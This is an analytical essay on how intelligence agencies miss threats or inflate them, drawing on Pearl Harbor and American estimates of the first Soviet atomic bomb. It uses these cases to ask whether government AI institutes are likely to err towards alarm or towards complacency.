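# Missed warnings and exaggerated threats: which way security agencies err, and what it suggests about government AI institutes

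## What is a warning failure, and how does it differ from threat inflation?

Governments keep security agencies, such as intelligence services and cyber defence centres, partly to learn of dangers before they arrive. A warning is a judgement, passed to someone who can act, that a specific harm may be coming. A warning failure occurs when the harm comes and the government is unprepared, because collectors saw no signs, analysts misread them or officials did nothing. Threat inflation is a different fault, in which somebody presents a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports.

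Several governments now also run AI institutes, which test AI models and advise on their risks. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers disagree about whether these institutes will exaggerate dangers or overlook them, and both sides cite the history of the older security agencies.

Those who expect alarmism cite threats that turned out to be smaller than claimed. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but the United States was ahead by ten to one in long-range missiles (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In 2002 Western intelligence services said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, relying too heavily on an unreliable defector (Gomez, *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, 2025). The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National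 Security* makes a similar charge about AI, arguing that an unsubstantiated story of an arms race and speculative fears for human survival are used to justify a hasty rollout of military AI. That criticism is aimed at industry technologists and military programmes, so using it, or the missile gap, to predict that government AI institutes will be alarmist is an argument by analogy.

Those who fear the opposite cite missed attacks. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency compares recent incidents involving AI agents to the signals that accumulated before 11 September 2001. The article proposes a council of AI laboratories and security officials that would meet weekly to piece together weak signals before the evidence is complete. The columnist Friedman, in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*,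 would rather raise a false alarm than fall victim to a real danger he had played down.

### From the first sign to protective action

A warning starts with collectors, who gather reports, intercepts and images. Analysts judge what these mean and pass the warning to a client, the official or government that the agency serves and that decides on its budget and leadership. Someone then has to act on the warning, for example by dispersing a fleet, closing a border or patching a computer system.

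The process can break at any of these points. In the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo, a strategic warning analyst with 30 years in the US Department of Defense, considers a shortage of information unusual. In most crises analysts have too many reports, and they can neither confirm nor refute a large share of them. A rumour that reaches them by several routes may look independently confirmed. Some apparent failures to collect information begin with analysis, because an agency that thinks an attack unlikely does not send its aircraft to look for one.

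Analysts work under time pressure and interpret new reports to fit what they already believe. Their opinions often differ widely, and a consensus judgement can hide this from the client. Grabo adds that there has probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right. This is weak evidence against the agencies, because when opinions range from "very likely" to "very unlikely", somebody will be right whatever happens, and it is hard to know beforehand who.

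A sound judgement is of no use if it stays inside the agency. Clients must know that they have received a warning, and must trust its source enough to act. Even then they may hold back, because mobilisation is expensive, frightens the public, and can provoke the attack it is meant to deter. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, mentions two further obstacles: clients are busy with other matters, and they remember earlier warnings that came to nothing.

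### Strategic and tactical, capability and intention

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of attack or development is likely, without its time or place. Tactical warning is notice of a particular attack, with a time, place or method precise enough to act on. Davis compares national defence to protecting a house from burglars. News that burglaries in the district are rising is strategic warning. The owner still cannot know when a burglar will come, but he can buy lights, better locks and an alarm. A neighbour's call that a man is at the kitchen window is tactical warning.

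On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a strategic warning that AI models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months away from broad availability. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported it as a warning about attacks that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. The recommended remedy, to patch faster and control access, was as general as the warning. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* says that outside experts doubted that the threat was wholly new.

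Grabo and Davis draw the line between strategic and tactical warning in different places. Grabo uses "tactical" only for warning given once an attack is under way or the forces can no longer turn back, so in her view a national agency that gives only tactical warning has already failed. Davis counts any warning of a specific incident as tactical, and expects some incidents to come as a surprise whatever the agencies do. Both hold that the two kinds depend on each other. Without strategic warning, nobody directs intelligence collectors to the right place, and officials may misread the late signals that do arrive.

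Warnings also combine judgements of capability with judgements of intention. An analyst might judge, for example, that an air force has 300 bombers able to reach the capital and that its commanders mean to use them this spring. Analysts can count bombers, at least in principle, but they have to infer intentions, which leaders can conceal or change. In September 1962 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis says they erred partly because they did not know how badly informed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about the seriousness of American warnings, something no count of weapons would have revealed.

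Errors in judging capability are usually a matter of degree. An underestimate rates a capability or danger as smaller or further off than it is, and an overestimate does the opposite. A prediction of whether an event will happen at all has four possible outcomes.

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency warns** | Correct warning (US analysts in 1990 on the violent break-up of Yugoslavia) | False alarm (reports in the first months of the Second World War of an imminent German attack in the west) |
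| **The agency reassures or stays silent** | Miss (Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962) | Correct reassurance (a forecast of peace in a year without war) |

Cases don't always fit neatly into one cell. The German attack of 1940 was real, but Hitler repeatedly postponed it, often at the last minute, so warnings that were accurate when the Dutch received them looked false. Grabo reports that the resulting disbelief contributed to a miss, when the French and the Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May. She also rejects the idea that an agency should always present the worst case, because it would soon lose all credibility. This is a serious problem for Friedman's preference, since a false alarm can make a later miss more likely.

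A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) cites the historian Avi Shlaim on an attacker who cancels his plans because he has lost the element of surprise. Conversely, the Cuban case was only a partial failure. The estimate was wrong about Soviet intentions, but it also included advice to continue surveillance in case missiles did arrive, and American intelligence did detect them.

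Agencies also deal in probabilities, so a single outcome is a poor test of their judgement. Grabo thinks that a judgement of even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. If an agency's 10 per cent judgements are accurate, the harm will not occur in about nine of every ten cases, and none of those judgements is a mistake. How often an agency misses a threat or warns of one that never arrives therefore depends heavily on its alarm threshold, the probability of harm above which it issues a warning.

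### Why the misses and the costly alarms are famous

When analysts correctly say that nothing will happen, there is no event to report and nobody holds an inquiry. Betts repeats an anecdote about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". Taken literally, the anecdote means he was right more than nine times in ten but wrong about both world wars.

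Correct warnings are hard to see for other reasons. Many are secret, and an agency can rarely prove that its forecast averted a disaster. Most false alarms are probably forgotten, because the feared event does not happen and the precautions cost little. People remember the ones that led a country into war or a large arms programme. Such wars are central to the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, which argues that states throughout history have started risky or needless wars to remove exaggerated dangers.

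In an essay that Bruce reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016), Davis observes that the public hears little when analysts fail to foresee good news, such as the collapse of the East German regime. An analyst who expects a hostile government to last longer than it does has in effect overestimated a danger.

Lists of famous failures thus come mainly from the most harmful cases in two cells of the table. They show what can go wrong and how, but not how often agencies err or whether they err more often towards alarm or reassurance.

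### Inflation, complacency and where they sit

Misses and false alarms are outcomes, while threat inflation and complacency are ways of treating evidence, so the outcome does not reliably show how the evidence was treated. Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, scholars quoted by the Cato Institute, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. An agency that accurately reports a 10 per cent danger has not inflated it, even if the danger never materialises, but a politician who describes the same danger as certain has inflated it even if the danger does materialise.

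Complacency is the opposite fault, in which an agency keeps a reassuring belief after the evidence available at the time should have weakened it. An agency can miss an event without being complacent if it correctly judged the event improbable and the event happened anyway. To establish either fault, a critic has to reconstruct what the evidence supported before the outcome was known. Davis warns in the essay on analysts that hindsight distorts this reconstruction because critics overestimate how well they would have done.

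Threat inflation sometimes starts with political leaders rather than analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes President Truman's campaign to persuade a war-weary public of the dangers of communism, in which his secretary of state later admitted to using rhetoric "clearer than truth". More than five decades later, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld urged his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". Because the alarm came from political leaders in both cases, these examples are good evidence about leaders but weak evidence about the judgement of their agencies.

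Complacency, as people commonly use the word, likewise covers three situations that call for different remedies.

Analysts may misjudge the danger. On 6 October 1973 the CIA told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in an assessment that war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. The American post-mortem, quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, called the analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

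Analysts may see the danger and warn too weakly. Before the same war, according to the essay in Bruce, the chairman of the intelligence community's Warning Committee was ready to sound an alarm in two successive weeks. Each time he consulted the CIA's Middle East experts and deferred to them, because they knew the region and he did not. A supervisor of military analysts recalled that his team kept delaying the alarm to wait for one more sign, and the war began before they sounded it.

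A client may also receive a warning and not act on it. Davis reads the public record on 11 September 2001 as showing that intelligence gave strategic warning and officials believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match. Davis reports that some observers call this "inconvenient warning", because acting on it would have meant expense, disruption and quarrels with interest groups. "Complacency" is a slightly misleading name for such cases, because the officials believed the warning but were unwilling to do what it called for. An AI institute whose minister shelves an accurate report would be in the same position as the intelligence agencies in Davis's account.

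### Is every surprise an intelligence failure?

After a disaster, journalists and politicians tend to blame an "intelligence failure". Gomez, who has worked in and with the American intelligence community for decades, objects that the term has no agreed definition. People apply it when agencies fail to predict an event, when leaders ignore good intelligence, and when other parts of government fall short. One author called the coronavirus pandemic the worst intelligence failure in American history, while also describing a steady series of intelligence warnings about it.

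Gomez argues more broadly that some surprises are impossible to foresee. Analysts had warned for months that the Afghan government would probably collapse after an American withdrawal. But they had no sign that President Ashraf Ghani would flee on 15 August 2021 or that the army would give way when it did, and the speed of the collapse surprised even the Taliban. In November 1989, an East German official made muddled remarks at a press conference that no agency could have forecast, and they sent crowds to the Berlin Wall within hours.

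The Afghan example is persuasive, since the strategic warning existed and only the date was missing. The Berlin example is weaker because, although nobody could have named the day the Wall would open, the experts can be faulted for misjudging the trend. According to the essay in Bruce, on the day it opened CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Wall was unlikely to come down soon. A senior analyst who had been wrong later conceded that the deepest experts had taken the longest to see what was happening.

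Betts goes further than Gomez, arguing that no reorganisation will abolish intelligence failures because evidence is ambiguous and judgement ambivalent. Leaders also often dismiss correct estimates, he says, so intelligence failure cannot be separated from policy failure. He argues that the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointed devil's advocates, are either impractical or create new problems. Grabo replies that few people in intelligence accept such pessimism. She says that where a warning would have mattered, there had nearly always been significant signs, but analysts ignored them, misread them or failed to present them convincingly.

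Betts and Grabo disagree less than they seem to. Grabo allows that some errors are inevitable, and Betts does not claim that any particular disaster had to happen. They differ mainly over who makes the worst mistakes. Betts says leaders do, while Grabo finds that misperception and faulty analysis have caused most warning failures. Her finding deserves some extra weight because she is criticising her own profession. A narrow definition of intelligence failure shifts blame from agencies to their clients, which is convenient for people who have worked in agencies, though that does not make it wrong. On either view, a surprised public or minister does not prove that the agency missed the threat. That depends on whether the agency called the event unlikely, did not raise it, or gave a warning that someone else set aside.

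## Why was the attack on Pearl Harbor not expected?

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, bringing the United States into the Second World War. Ten days earlier, American leaders had told their commanders to expect a Japanese attack, but the leaders did not expect one in Hawaii. Historians disagree about whether the signs of the raid were lost among irrelevant reports, the Americans underrated the Japanese, or there were no clear signs to find.

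### What Washington knew

In September 1940 American cryptanalysts solved Purple, the machine cipher that protected Japan's most important diplomatic messages. The historian David Kahn, in a 1991 article republished by HistoryNet, says they went on to read most Purple messages within hours. Officers carried the important decrypts, code-named Magic, to the president and a handful of officials. On 5 November 1941 the Americans read that Tokyo was preparing its "absolutely final proposal" to the United States. On 28 November they read of a plan to use false weather forecasts to tell Japanese diplomats that relations were in danger. In early December Tokyo ordered its embassies and consulates to destroy their codes.

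The Americans knew much less about the Japanese fleet. They could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in its main code, so they followed its ships largely by call signs and by the direction of their radio signals.

On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, sent a "war warning" to the Pacific and Asiatic fleets. He told them to expect "an aggressive move by Japan" within days. The message, which Navy investigators later filed as the Hart Inquiry's *Exhibit No. 8* (1941), named the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula, and possibly Borneo, but not Hawaii.

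There was good evidence that these places were targets. Admiral Royal Ingersoll, who helped to draft the warning, said in testimony collected in the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* that the Japanese had gathered landing craft suited only to the Far East. The Joint Committee's *Despatches on Kra Peninsula Alert (1941)* shows that on 2 December American forces reported 21 transports at anchor in Camranh Bay, Indochina. Japan attacked the Philippines, Thailand and British Malaya within hours of the raid on Hawaii.

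Stark testified that he and his advisers thought a raid on Hawaii possible but generally did not expect one. Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the war planner who drafted the warning, said that he had expected some kind of attack there. He said he left Hawaii out of the warning because he did not believe that Japan would land troops there. His account is hard to reconcile with a message meant to put the fleet in Hawaii on guard, and he gave it after the attack.

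### What the commanders in Hawaii did

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that protected its base. The warning directed Kimmel to "execute an appropriate defensive deployment". Turner took this to mean scouting, carriers at sea and a high state of readiness, but the Navy Department preferred to leave such details to its commanders, and Stark asked for no report. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, could not recall encountering the phrase before. According to Kimmel's war plans officer, Charles McMorris, the fleet's deployment did not change materially, except that carriers delivered aircraft to Midway and Wake islands.

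To guard against sabotage, Short kept his aircraft close together, which also made them easier to bomb. He assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army had alerted its radar, guns and fighters. Both assumptions appear in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), in which the Central Intelligence Group, a forerunner of the CIA, summarised the findings of a joint congressional committee.

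More signs reached Hawaii in the first week of December. The Japanese navy changed its call signs after one month instead of the usual six. On 2 December Kimmel's intelligence officer reported having no reliable information on four Japanese carriers, and Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. Between 3 and 6 December Kimmel received four reports that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, and he passed none of them to Short. Short later said that nothing would have affected him more than this news, although some testimony suggests he had heard it another way.

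On 6 December the FBI gave the Army and Navy the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a member of the Mori family in Honolulu about aircraft, searchlights and ships. An assistant intelligence officer took it to Short that evening. Short and his intelligence chief saw nothing alarming in it and suggested that he was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

That evening, officials in Washington had the first 13 parts of a 14-part Japanese reply to the United States, but nobody took them to Stark or General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Another message, intercepted the next morning, told the Japanese ambassadors to deliver the reply at 1 p.m., 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. Stark hesitated to pass on the news because he thought the Pacific outposts were already alert. Marshall tried to warn them all, but the Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, and the officer responsible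 did not tell Marshall this.

Shortly before the raid, the destroyer *Ward* attacked a midget submarine near the harbour entrance. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the first Japanese aircraft were in the air by then. Army radar picked them up more than 130 miles from Oahu, but nobody raised the alarm.

### Signals hidden by noise

The best-known explanation comes from *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. She distinguished signals, which point to the event that later happens, from noise, the mass of irrelevant and contradictory reports around them. In her account, the Americans had signals of the attack but could not pick them out beforehand. The signals stood out afterwards because readers then knew what to look for.

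Wohlstetter argued that other intelligence suggested Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had made America less vigilant, according to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Commanders had put the forces in Hawaii on alert in June, July and October 1941, but no attack followed.

Kahn disagrees with Wohlstetter, but some of his figures support her. Between 1 August and 6 December the Americans intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. In one of the Hawaiian messages, Tokyo told its consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into small areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack this looked like a plan for bombing, but at the time officials took it as a sign of Japanese thoroughness or a wish to shorten messages. The congressional committee agreed that the message did not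 prove a bomb plot, but faulted the intelligence and war plans staffs in Washington for not sending it to Hawaii.

Some of this "noise" was accurate. The reports about the Philippines were signals of a different attack that Japan was also preparing. Washington correctly expected Japan to strike there, but seems to have given too little thought to a second target.

### "So far from Japan"

Other writers put more weight on American beliefs about Japanese ability. During the congressional hearings of 1945–46, Edward Morgan, a lawyer who later drafted the majority report, asked Kimmel why he had left the fleet in harbour after the war warning. Kimmel, using a racial insult, replied that he had never thought the Japanese "could pull off such an attack, so far from Japan". The exchange appears in Dower (2010), in *The Failure of Imagination*.

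Caesar Nafrada and Joseph Caddell took the title of a 2021 article, *Never Thought They Could Pull Off Such an Attack*, from this remark. In *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2024), they restate its argument that some American intelligence officers understood the threat from Japan's regular forces, but too few of them held important posts to overcome their colleagues' prejudices.

Morgan recalled the conversation years later, and it concerns only one commander, so the Navy's correspondence about torpedoes is stronger evidence. In a letter of February 1941, the Hart Inquiry's *Exhibit No. 17* (1941), the Chief of Naval Operations told Kimmel that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully, and that the harbour's shallow water therefore limited the need for protective nets. Kimmel's reply of 12 March, the Hart Inquiry's *Exhibit No. 18* (1941), recommended no nets until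 a lighter kind was developed.

Evidence against the 75-foot rule had begun to appear before the attack. In July 1940 British aircraft had attacked the French battleship *Richelieu* with torpedoes at Dakar, where the charted depth was seven fathoms, or 42 feet. In June 1941 the Chief of Naval Operations sent a letter qualifying the rule in light of recent developments (Hart Inquiry, *Exhibit No. 19*). The ships at Pearl Harbor still had no nets in December. The writer Steve Twomey told National Geographic (2016) that the Japanese had fitted extra fins to their torpedoes to stop them diving too deep, and that the 40 aircraft carrying them did the most damage.

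General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence in 1941, later admitted to a broader misjudgement. He and his colleagues had judged Japan by its past performance, which he compared to judging a power plant by its past output. In a 1948 article, extracted in Longreads' *From 1948*, he wrote that they had no reason to doubt this yardstick, but that it was "wholly false."

In the CIA essay *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, Northridge recalls popular beliefs that the Japanese could copy but not invent, and that poor eyesight made them bad pilots. Yet foreign military attachés in China had seen Japanese armies fight well and were impressed by the power of the army's air force. Dower adds that Japan was building military aircraft at more than twice the rate the Americans estimated. That error helps to explain the shock of the following months better than it explains the surprise in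 Hawaii, because Kimmel could not have inferred from a correct production figure that a raid was coming.

Northridge also remembers a general view that Japan would not attack the United States because it could not hope to win. People who held this view were inferring Japan's intentions from its capabilities. That inference was unsafe because, as Dower shows from records of Japanese policy meetings, the leaders in Tokyo thought their country was declining and that they had to take the risk.

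Prejudice cannot have been the whole explanation, and Dower himself calls racism only part of it. Kimmel wrote to Stark in February 1941 that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. In March the commanders of the Army and Navy air defences in Hawaii described a sudden air attack on the fleet that might come with no warning from intelligence. According to a history by the Naval History and Heritage Command, virtually every carrier strike of the Second World War, whether American, British or Japanese, achieved tactical surprise. Navies that respected their enemies were surprised too, so contempt for the Japanese is not needed to explain why nobody in Hawaii knew the hour of the attack.

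Wohlstetter's account better explains how Washington read its messages, including why it neglected the harbour reports and why the war warning did not mention Hawaii. Underestimation better explains the lack of torpedo nets, since Kimmel and the Navy Department decided against them months before the confusing reports of November. It also helps explain why officers prepared so little for a raid they had described in writing. The two accounts are compatible, because analysts use their existing beliefs, including those about an enemy's skill, to decide which reports are noise.

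### Did the intercepts contain a warning?

Kahn rejects Wohlstetter's premise and writes that "there were no true signals." Japan told none of its diplomats about the plan, sent no radio message that named Pearl Harbor as a target, and kept its strike force silent throughout the voyage. On this view, the Americans were surprised because they had no means of collecting the information they needed, not because they overlooked a warning in their files. That information might have come from a spy at the top of the Japanese government or from regular flights over Japan.

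Kahn is largely right about tactical warning, meaning notice precise enough to act on. Kimmel and Short testified that Washington had deprived them of Magic messages that would have completely changed their estimates. But American forces in the Philippines had a Purple machine, and the Japanese surprised them as well. Station HYPO (2018) quotes Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Navy's radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, as saying that a machine there would not have materially changed decisions at Pearl Harbor.

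Kahn's standard for a signal is too strict, though, because a report that doesn't name the target can still be useful if it is evidence that an attack there is more likely. In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a rumour that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* says that the United States lacked the intelligence assets in Japan to investigate the rumour. The rumour partly supports Kahn, since better intelligence collection might have confirmed it, but it did name Pearl Harbor, which counts against him.

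The missing carriers are a more difficult case. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applies a Bayesian model, which revises the probability of an attack as each piece of evidence arrives. It concludes that the fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. Kahn points out that the carriers had also vanished from the radio traffic in February and July 1941. Both times, American operators correctly guessed that the ships were near Japan. That made the same guess reasonable in December, although two earlier cases could not justify much confidence in it.

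A calculation with invented numbers shows how little evidence a commander might have needed to justify precautions. Suppose he gave a raid on Hawaii a 5 per cent chance, and the carriers were twice as likely to fall silent before such a raid as otherwise. Their silence would double the odds of a raid from 1:19 to 2:19, raising its probability to about 9.5 per cent. Grabo thinks a probability of 10 per cent would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. A raid would still have been unlikely, but the possible loss was large enough to make precautions sensible.

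American choices caused part of the gap in collection. The Japanese tracked radio signals from American patrol aircraft and learned that all the patrols were flying south-west of Oahu. The strike force approached from the north. McMorris agreed that a long-distance patrol would have been appropriate, but said that commanders had to weigh it against other needs. A search to the north might have found the fleet even without a spy in Tokyo.

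### A correct warning and a reassuring belief

Washington's strategic warning of war was correct and reached Hawaii in time, but the congressional committee found that commanders continued to believe that "Hawaii was safe from an air attack". The committee held the Army and Navy commands in Hawaii directly responsible for the failure to meet the attack. It also criticised officers in Washington for handling Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, with too little skill and imagination.

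The evidence made it reasonable to expect the main attack in South-East Asia. Continuing to rely on shallow water as a defence against torpedoes was closer to complacency, because the attack at Dakar and the Navy's letter of June 1941 should have weakened confidence in that defence.

The same commanders were too alarmed about sabotage. Conspiracy theories about the disloyalty of Japanese immigrants had circulated in the United States for four decades, according to TIME. Nafrada and Caddell describe the suspicions of saboteurs in Hawaii as unproven. Short's precautions against sabotage left his aircraft more exposed to the bombers.

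## Why did American estimates put the first Soviet atomic bomb four years too late?

After the war, American officials set up the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), later part of the CIA, to combine intelligence from separate agencies. They did so partly because they blamed poor communication for the disaster at Pearl Harbor. One of the office's tasks, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), was to estimate when the Soviet Union would first produce an atomic bomb. A CIA report gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan.

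The first Soviet atomic bomb should have been easier to forecast than most new technologies. The Americans had already built an atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, their wartime programme, and they were watching a single rival.

### The forecasts

Steury traces the official estimates, and Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects those of scientists, soldiers and politicians. The years in brackets count from the date of each forecast.

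| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace (1952–55) |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years (1950–65) |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps 6 years (1951) |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years if the work was secret (1960–65) |
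| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years (1947) |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years (about 1951) |
| October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | ORE's nuclear analysts | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, and possibly not before 1970 |
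| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 "remotely possible", mid-1953 most probable |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of American agencies | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable |
| **29 August 1949** | | **First Soviet test** |

The official "most probable" date was nearly four years too late, and even the "earliest possible" date was ten months too late. Only Vandenberg's first guess was too early, and by April 1946 he was writing that the Soviets might need up to five years.

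Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that an Anglo-American trust under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The physicists who predicted an earlier date had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them able. But knowing the science did not guarantee a good forecast. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come".

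Many forecasters were also vague about what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, to a first test or to a stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. ORE's estimate of October 1946 is hard to judge for the same reason, because it referred to developing a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. Burr (2009) says that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. If "production" meant a steady output of weapons, the estimate was about right. This ambiguity does not excuse the later estimates, since the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to President Truman that July, referred plainly to the "first atomic bomb".

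### The American timetable

Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the estimators, later wrote in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that engineers ran his section and approached the Soviet programme as they would a construction job. They worked out the shortest time each task could take, then judged how far behind that the work was likely to fall.

American analysts used their own country's experience to estimate the shortest time the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. A bomb needs either a rare form of uranium, which makes up less than 1 per cent of the natural metal, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviet Union had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first operated in December 1942. They assumed "in the worst case" that Soviet progress from then on would match the American rate, which made January 1950 the earliest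 date for a Soviet bomb.

The American rate would have predicted the date of the Soviet test accurately. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942 and the first American test was on 16 July 1945, about 31 and a half months later. Lowenhaupt's section later learned that the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test.

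The close match is partly luck, since the Soviet programme had advantages and handicaps that the American one lacked, but it does show where the "earliest possible" date went wrong. The analysts dated the first Soviet reactor to the middle or end of 1947, and counting the same interval from the end of that year gives mid-1950. Their reactor date was six months to a year too late, which accounts for nearly all the error.

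The dates suggest that American experience offered a sound timetable for the Soviet bomb, although Steury says it did not. The analysts seem to have erred by treating that timetable's date, mid-1950, as the worst case and adding three years for delays to reach their "most probable" date.

### The assumed bottlenecks

According to Steury, the estimate slipped to 1953 mainly because analysts believed the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore and could not buy the equipment it needed abroad, though he does not quantify the effect of each belief. The ore shortage was real. The United States controlled nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. But analysts based their figures for Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys, and they had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Ural Mountains that the Soviet Union was mining by 1946.

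The analysts received evidence against the ore figures from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory there was making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 other sources had confirmed an order for 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity. American firms made only three to five tons a year, for non-nuclear uses. Calcium this pure can be used to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make 60 tons of uranium. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have taken less than four years to use up all the ore in the analysts' estimate.

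Either the ore figures were too low or the Soviet Union was planning a programme that it did not have the ore to supply. In June 1947 the analysts trusted their ore figures and chose the second explanation. They reported that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, that the known ore could not support "a project of this size", and that the work was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris". Burr says that ORE failed to consider the calcium, but the June 1947 report discusses it at length.

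American analysts later corrected the ore figures without changing the date. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet reserves had been too low. It therefore raised its forecast of the number of bombs but still expected the first one in mid-1953. A year later the State Department, in a note on the joint estimate of 1 July 1949, put existing Soviet stocks at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, with most new supplies coming from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Lowenhaupt says this probably represented 850 tons of metal. By his figures, one large reactor would have needed about 350 tons for its first load and a year's operation. Scarce ore could still limit the size of a Soviet arsenal, but it was no longer a good reason to expect the first bomb as late as 1953.

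By then the estimators were also worried about heavy water. A reactor of this kind needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water. The Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. The State Department's note said that if the Soviet Union used only heavy-water reactors, its stock of heavy water was the "absolutely limiting factor" and it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The note did not rule out graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Reliable intelligence about heavy water thus drew attention to a part of the programme that did not determine the date of the first bomb.

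Groves worried more about factories than about ore or reactors. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves consulted American industrialists in May and June 1945. A DuPont official, recalling an ammonia plant the company had built in Moscow, said that Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death". Union Carbide's vice president thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the rare form of uranium. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated that a plutonium plant would take at least four or five years, assuming the Soviet Union already had the basic plans.

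Carpenter's figure implied a date of 1949 or 1950. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so his estimate was the relevant one. Union Carbide's estimate of ten years was for a diffusion plant, which the Soviet Union did not yet need. In a June 1948 magazine article, Groves still cited the diffusion plant and its 12,000 construction drawings to argue that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a bomb, even with complete American blueprints.

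His low opinion of Soviet science also didn't match its record. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, Leningrad had the European continent's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, only months after Roosevelt set up his.

### Espionage and Stalin

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had supplied details of the American design. Burr says that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though historians still disagree about its importance. If he is right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies, which is close to the forecast by Bethe and Seitz and within the range ORE gave in 1946. Analysts who did not know about the spying could therefore reasonably have been a year or two late, but this leaves about two to three years of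 the error in the "most probable" date unexplained.

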